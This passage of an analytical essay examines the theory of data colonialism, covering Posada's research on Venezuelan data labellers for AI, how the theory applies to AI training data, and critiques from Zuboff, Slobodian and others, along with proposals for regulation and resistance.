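Julian Posada contributed a story about Eduardo, a former employee of Venezuela's environment ministry who turned to teaching and then to labelling data for the platform Appen from his home in Coro. Tasks appeared at any hour and quickly disappeared, so Eduardo organised other workers into a Telegram group. Their membership fees paid for a programmer in Spain to build a bot that alerts them to new tasks. Some members use several accounts at once, which the platform forbids. They have little reason to care about the quality of the data, and according to Posada, the platform loses clients as a result.

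Posada's full study was published as a book in October 2026. It combines interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, with analyses of web traffic and of the instructions that annotators receive, according to *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an excerpt published the following month. The excerpt follows María, Rogelio and their two children, who had emigrated to Colombia and returned when both parents lost their livelihoods because of the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive and used an old school computer to label cars, signs and buildings until he had earned 18 cents. Soon the whole family was working. They made $20 on their best day, in December 2020, but by the summer of 2021 they could not reach the $5 a week that Hive required for a payout.

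Posada says that this family's story is not exceptional, though 38 interviews aren't enough to show what a typical worker earns. Much of the family's work was on images of roads, shops and warehouses, so it is only indirectly connected to today's chatbots. Posada makes the connection more directly in an earlier story, noting that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, also depended on people to judge its answers during training.

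Posada shares Couldry and Mejias's interest in colonial history but departs from their theory. The central idea of Posada's book is "extractivism", Latin American critics' term for economies that depend on removing raw materials for the benefit of others. Posada uses it to connect data production with colonial power and the exploitation of labour. Couldry and Mejias had set labour aside as an explanation of what happens to users' data, whereas Posada starts from people who know they are working and expect to be paid.

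### How well the theory fits AI training

The original definition of data covers AI training fairly easily. A novel in a training set is data in the same sense as a shopping list in Google Keep. Couldry and Mejias's account of how resources come to seem "just there" also applies to AI training, perhaps better than to tracking, because much of the material was already in public view. Licensing complicates this account, because a company that pays for a licence accepts that the material has an owner. By 2024 the publisher Axel Springer and the social media platform Reddit had sold AI companies the right to use their content. However, the Reddit users who wrote the posts were not party to the sale.

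The theory's account of what people lose is also clearer when applied to AI training. A novelist whose book goes into a training set still has the book, but Mejias and Couldry point out that companies use such works to train machines that will do the same work faster and more cheaply. If that happens, the novelist loses income, which is easier to demonstrate than damage to the integrity of the self.

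The argument about the self applies to much less of AI training. A company that copies a book from 1990 isn't watching its author, and the author has no data relations with the company. Both ideas apply to people who talk to a chatbot every day, if its owner keeps and uses what they say. The comparison with the *Requerimiento* also applies to chatbot users, who click to accept some terms, but not to authors whose books are copied from the internet, because the company doesn't even pretend to ask them.

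The theory's treatment of labour needs the most revision. Couldry and Mejias set labour aside because users don't regard what they do as work. That reason doesn't apply to María and Rogelio's family, who were working for pay, however little, and Marx's account of labour-power already covers such work. Couldry and Mejias did speak to D'Alton about people in the Philippines who remove violent videos for very low wages, and in 2025 Couldry said that companies in the North depend on labour in the South to build and maintain AI. But neither remark fits their 2024 statement that data colonialism is not based on labour.

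If they dropped that statement, they could describe AI as combining culture taken without payment with labour bought very cheaply. This would bring the theory closer to historical colonialism, which took both goods and work, and restore some of the geography that the 2019 version played down. A company can copy the posts of someone in London as easily as those of someone in Coro, but the person in Coro is much more likely to be labelling pictures for a few cents. Colonial history explains only part of that difference. Venezuela has been independent for two centuries, and in Posada's account a recent economic collapse, followed by the pandemic, drove the family to this work.

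## What the critics dispute and how the authors reply

The theory's academic critics rarely defend the data companies. They object to the word "colonialism" and to what Couldry and Mejias conclude from it.

### Colonialism without violence

In 2019 the communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord objected that colonialism was brutally violent and data extraction is not. According to Couldry and Mejias, they argue that the methods platforms use to expand are therefore not colonialist. Segura and Waisbord prefer the term "data extractivism", which they think describes the exploitation correctly.

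Critics of the comparison with historical colonialism have a strong case, because nothing in the data economy comes near the death toll of the conquest of the Americas. *The Costs of Connection* invites the objection by comparing the two colonialisms under four verbs familiar from strategy video games: explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. Obia (2022) accepts the parallel in a review of the book, on the grounds that data colonialism destroys social space as we know it. "Exterminate" is the wrong word for that loss, though the loss may be serious.

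Couldry and Mejias reply that they define colonialism by its function, which "was to dispossess", as Mejias wrote in BigDataSur's *Some thoughts on decolonizing data* (2019). Violence was only one of its methods. In their 2021 article, they add that as colonial rule settled, law and supposedly scientific data collection took over some of the work that soldiers had done. In their view, the vision of the world's resources that allowed a few people to claim them all stayed the same. They also reject a suggestion they attribute to Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), that talk of data colonialism hides what historical colonialism was like. They think it draws attention to the continuities with historical colonialism.

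Colonial methods did change, but a colonial surveyor could work peacefully because soldiers had come first and could come back. Data companies had no such conquest to build on. Couldry and Mejias say that data colonialism needs less force because it builds on more than two centuries of capitalism. This is plausible and resembles Marx's idea of silent compulsion. But it makes capitalism the reason that data extraction can be peaceful, which supports the critics who say that capitalism explains the whole process.

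Some data collection does accompany force. Milan and Treré (2019), in *Big Data from the South(s)*, mention drones and radar used to monitor Mapuche communities in Chile who oppose companies' exploitation of land. But that conflict is over land, so it is better evidence that historical colonialism continues than that a new kind has begun. To answer Segura and Waisbord, Couldry and Mejias would need cases in which people who refuse commercial data extraction meet with force or lose something they can't live without. Such cases are most likely to be found among people whose work depends on an app.

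If they can't, "extractivism" may be the safer word. A writer who uses it, as Posada does, can still draw on colonial history, and gives up only the claim that a new colonialism has begun and the accompanying forecast of a new capitalism.

### One theory for every place

Milan and Treré warned against "data universalism" in their introduction to the special issue where Couldry and Mejias first set out their theory in full. The term means treating the spread of data collection as though it happened outside history and any particular society. Milan and Treré thought critics of big data were as prone to this as its promoters, because most critics had Western democracies in mind. They welcomed Couldry and Mejias's idea and did not direct the warning at them, but others did. In a 2019 post, Halkort argued that the analysis of data must start from specific historical and geographical contexts.

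Segura and Waisbord argue that data collection can't spread in Latin America as it did in Europe and North America, because the region's information infrastructure has been less developed over the past half century. Couldry and Mejias call this an important point, but reply that China went from little data collection to a great deal in less than fifty years. They also point to Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in Africa and elsewhere free access to a limited part of the internet. The Chinese example shows only that rapid change is possible, and few governments have the Chinese state's power to direct it. Free Basics is better evidence, because Facebook was supplying the connection that Segura and Waisbord said was missing.

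Couldry and Mejias's general answer is to separate what the promoters of big data want from what happens. The promoters make the same claims everywhere, and Couldry and Mejias think a theory has to be just as general to oppose them. The two say they don't make the mistake of assuming that data collection has the same effects everywhere. The distinction is sound and meets Halkort's objection if they keep to it, but they don't always. Their claim that tracking damages the "minimal integrity of the self" is about effects, and they apply it to people in general.

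The distinction doesn't answer Calzati's criticism, in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2021), that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism, the "quantifier sector" and the self as having fixed essences, and so overlook the material conditions that produced them. Their reply to Segura and Waisbord tends to confirm this for colonialism, since they argue there that the methods vary while a core remains. They could answer that any concept covering five centuries must pick out something constant. They would then have to show that this constant explains something, and isn't just what is left once they remove everything that changed.

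In 2017, before the theory existed, the digital labour scholar Antonio Casilli criticised what he called the "neocolonialism pitfall", in which writers treat any unequal relation between countries as colonial. He thought this reduced people in formerly colonised countries to victims of outside power, with no part in changing anything. Couldry and Mejias write a good deal about resistance, so his point about victims applies less to them than his point about unequal relations. They see colonialism wherever companies extract data, which leaves their theory few ways to tell a colonial relation from one that is only unequal.

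Two related theories, Michael Kwet's digital colonialism and Mirca Madianou's technocolonialism, are easier to define because they apply to particular places. Kwet thinks American technology companies continue an older economic imperialism through their control over software, platforms and networks, which gives them influence over politics and culture as well as the economy. Madianou argues that data practices in humanitarian aid extract value and discriminate between groups in ways shaped by colonial history.

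Couldry and Mejias think Kwet's and Madianou's theories are too narrow. They say that Kwet pays little attention to Chinese companies, and that one could redescribe his argument as surveillance capitalism in a formerly colonised setting. They ask whether Madianou's theory covers welfare claimants in the United States, whom officials also track and score. If it does, its special connection with the Global South weakens.

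Renata Ávila Pinto, who runs the Open Knowledge Foundation, takes an even broader view than Couldry and Mejias. In an interview with Hashemi (2026) in *Digital Colonialism*, she called digital colonialism a conflict between the richest one per cent and everyone else, and said it had never been a matter of North against South. On this view, Europeans are colonised too, by a small group in California. But when the term is stretched this far, it is hard to see what "colonialism" adds to "inequality".

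A good test would compare how the same company behaves in different countries. Kwet's and Madianou's theories imply that it should behave worse in places with a colonial past than in equally poor places without one. Couldry and Mejias expect extraction everywhere, with the worst harm where it meets the legacy of colonialism. For years, Facebook reported earning many times more per user in the United States and Canada than in Africa, Asia or Latin America. This is awkward for all of these theories, because extraction measured in money was heaviest in Facebook's home country, whereas the Spanish Empire extracted wealth mainly from its colonies.

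### Colonialism or capitalism

The best-known account of data extraction, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), explains it through capitalism alone. Zuboff argues that Google, and then other companies, collected more data about people's behaviour than they needed to run their services. They used the surplus to predict what people would do and sold the predictions to advertisers, which gave them a reason to steer behaviour so that the predictions came true. Zuboff makes colonial comparisons, writing that "we are the native peoples now", but they are not part of her explanation.

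Couldry and Mejias disagree with Zuboff mainly about how deep the problem goes. They read Zuboff as describing a recent and deviant form of American capitalism, which reform could correct. In their 2019 article on regulation, they object that data extraction is now too widespread to be ended by reforming a few rogue companies. This is a good argument, but a Marxist could make it without referring to colonialism.

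The historian Quinn Slobodian made a fuller argument against the colonial comparison in *Digital Bandung*, his 2026 essay for The Ideas Letter. Slobodian is glad that critics of technology companies now write about power, land and energy instead of brainwashing. He also accepts that the word "empire" may help to mobilise people. But he argues that it adds little to the analysis, and that the writers who use it have too simple a picture of real empires.

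Slobodian says that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people don't notice the harvesting of their data until someone tells them. To call this colonialism, one would have to say that they have internalised their oppression, which is a contested idea. Couldry and Mejias think data collection has come to seem natural, but in 2019 they also wrote of a "fundamental unease" about surveillance across much of the population. If so, many people notice it and put up with it, which weakens Slobodian's contrast, though resenting an app is still very different from living under a foreign governor.

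Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens, such as interpreters at the time of the conquest, but Slobodian also argues that intermediaries were essential throughout colonial history. Empires tried to get the most revenue for the least expense, so they ruled through local authorities and traded through local merchants, known as compradors. He adds that colonialism involved exchange, however unequal. The silver mine at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, mattered more because China wanted silver and had little use for most other European goods than because of what the mine sent to Spain.

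This is good history, but Slobodian doesn't say who the digital compradors are. The city government of Recife, which was ready to share data from its street clocks with a private company, is a fair candidate. If there are many like it, Couldry and Mejias could easily add compradors to their theory, and the colonialism it describes would look more like historical colonialism. But they would have to give up the simpler picture in which a few companies face everyone else.

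The pleasure people get from their devices is harder to fit into Couldry and Mejias's theory. Slobodian borrows the phrase "box of delights" from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who use it for phones and similar devices. People can watch films, hear voices they admire, and make fewer trips to distant shops. The convenience is often real, although Couldry and Mejias write of a "myth of convenience". They can reply that a benefit doesn't make a bargain fair, and that people might have the same films and shops without the tracking. The second reply would be much more convincing if large services that don't track people could match the existing ones on price and quality.

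Slobodian also points out that many users profit from the companies. More than half of Americans hold shares in them, directly or through pensions and other funds, so they gain when the harvesting of their data raises share prices. He says it is hard to find a parallel in the history of empires. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles" instead of "digital natives", because they are exploited but also benefit.

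This claim is the most original part of the essay, but it fits some people much better than others. Share ownership in the United States is very unequal, so for many of those Americans the gain must be small. Slobodian limits the claim to the Global North, and it hardly applies to a Venezuelan family labelling images for a few dollars a week. His history is also imprecise. He describes creoles as settlers who intermarried with indigenous people, but in Spanish America the word usually meant people of European descent born there. They led the movements for independence and often kept indigenous people subordinate afterwards, which makes "digital creoles" a less hopeful name than he intends.

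Couldry and Mejias answered Slobodian in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* on 1 December 2026. They took the argument to be that "colonialism" can be only a loose metaphor here, and that it distracts from how "plain old capitalism" works. They agree that capitalism still orders the world. They say they aim to trace the colonial continuities that led to capitalism's present stage, without treating the present as "a cheap copy of the past". They also insist on distinguishing empire from colonialism.

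Much of Slobodian's history is about how empires governed, but on Couldry and Mejias's definition, a company can be a coloniser without governing anyone. The evidence about local rulers therefore does little to weaken their theory. The evidence about pleasures and pensions is a stronger objection because it concerns who gains from the taking.

Couldry and Mejias are closer to their critics than the exchange suggests. In the preface to *The Costs of Connection*, they had already written that the new colonialism is "driven by the imperatives of capitalism". They still have to show what colonialism explains that capitalism doesn't. One answer is the connection between data and race. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom explains discrimination on platforms through "racial capitalism", the idea that capitalism organises itself through race. Couldry and Mejias reply that racial capitalism makes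 most sense when traced back to its colonial origins. They are probably right about where it began, but an origin five centuries ago doesn't show that companies are starting a new colonialism today.

Couldry and Mejias also reply that data extraction will lead to a new stage of capitalism. Slobodian doesn't discuss this forecast, although it is the clearest difference between data colonialism and theories of capitalism. The forecast would gain support if companies of every kind came to depend on data from people's lives as factories once depended on wage labour. If most of the profit came from software, chips and market power instead, Slobodian would have the stronger case.

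### Regulation, refusal and the state

Couldry and Mejias want more from politics than better privacy law. They regard the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law of 2018, as an important symbolic challenge because it treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But it relies on consent, and they argue that consent means little when companies can combine scattered records and draw conclusions that nobody agreed to. Much of the data that affects how companies treat a person comes from patterns across millions of other people.

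The legal scholar Julie Cohen has proposed a principle of "semantic discontinuity", which would limit the combining of separate data sets. Couldry and Mejias like the idea but doubt that it could survive as law, since companies collect data precisely to combine it. It also wouldn't restrict collection itself, which they think people must challenge. For the same reason, they oppose letting people own and sell their data. This might pay people better, but it would also make continuous collection seem legitimate.

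Couldry and Mejias's underlying demand is that people reject the rationality of extraction, the belief that the only way to knowledge is to collect and process ever more data about human life. In the interview with D'Alton, they said that regulation had a role but was "unlikely ever to be enough", because it doesn't aim to change how people live.

It is much less clear what anyone should do in practice. The book's last chapter offers "seamfulness", Janet Vertesi's term, which here means insisting on boundaries to the flow of data, and "paranodality", Mejias's own term for the space outside a network's nodes and links, where people might escape surveillance and imagine other ways to live. Obia, who admires the rest of the book, thinks these ideas are inadequate to the problem it describes. He suggests regulating the whole system so that extracting data is no longer a business model for platforms.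 This is a good reply to Couldry and Mejias because they mostly object to laws that manage data collection, and a law could instead forbid much of it.

Couldry and Mejias's proposals became more practical in 2021, when they described the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, which they were helping to create with their colleague Juan Ortiz Freuler. Its principles include boycotts of extractive technology, and taxes and sanctions on the largest companies. Governments would refuse to buy these companies' products or accept them free. The movement also aims to take back data on behalf of the people who generate it. This aim conflicts somewhat with Couldry and Mejias's opposition to data ownership, unless a community would hold the data together and nobody could sell it.

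The name recalls the states that refused to join either side in the Cold War. Slobodian looks to the same history but gives governments a larger role. His title refers to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where leaders of Asian and African countries, many of them newly independent, met. In the 1970s and 1980s, Latin American governments called for a New International Information Order to end rich countries' control of cables, news agencies and broadcasting. Slobodian sees a successor in Brazil, which has taken legal action against Elon Musk's platform X and is promoting domestic data centres.

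Couldry and Mejias trust the state less. They warned in 2021 that "technological sovereignty" can be as dangerous as data colonialism when it turns into nationalism, citing Russia and Iran. Four years later they applied the theory to developments in the US government, so they don't see that government as a safe protector either. Slobodian concedes part of this, since China has gone furthest towards digital independence and has restricted political freedom while doing so. But boycotts alone are unlikely to change how companies this large behave, and most of the measures Couldry and Mejias want, such as taxes and sanctions, need a government to impose them.

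Slobodian also takes from Vili Lehdonvirta's *Cloud Empires* (2022) the idea that people who find work through platforms are beginning to form a class, as they meet online and develop ways to cope with the algorithms that manage them. Software engineers have objected to their employers' contracts with the Pentagon. Slobodian mentions data trusts and platform co-operatives as ways to share control, and thinks users who see that they help create value could claim part of the profits.

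Couldry and Mejias have reason to be wary of that last step, because a user who shares in the profits from data has a reason to want more of it collected, just as a pension saver does. This argument is weaker against labour organising, which can win better pay without giving anyone a stake in surveillance. It is also weaker against local campaigns such as the one in Cerrillos, which won concessions from Google without asking anyone to reject the rationality of extraction.
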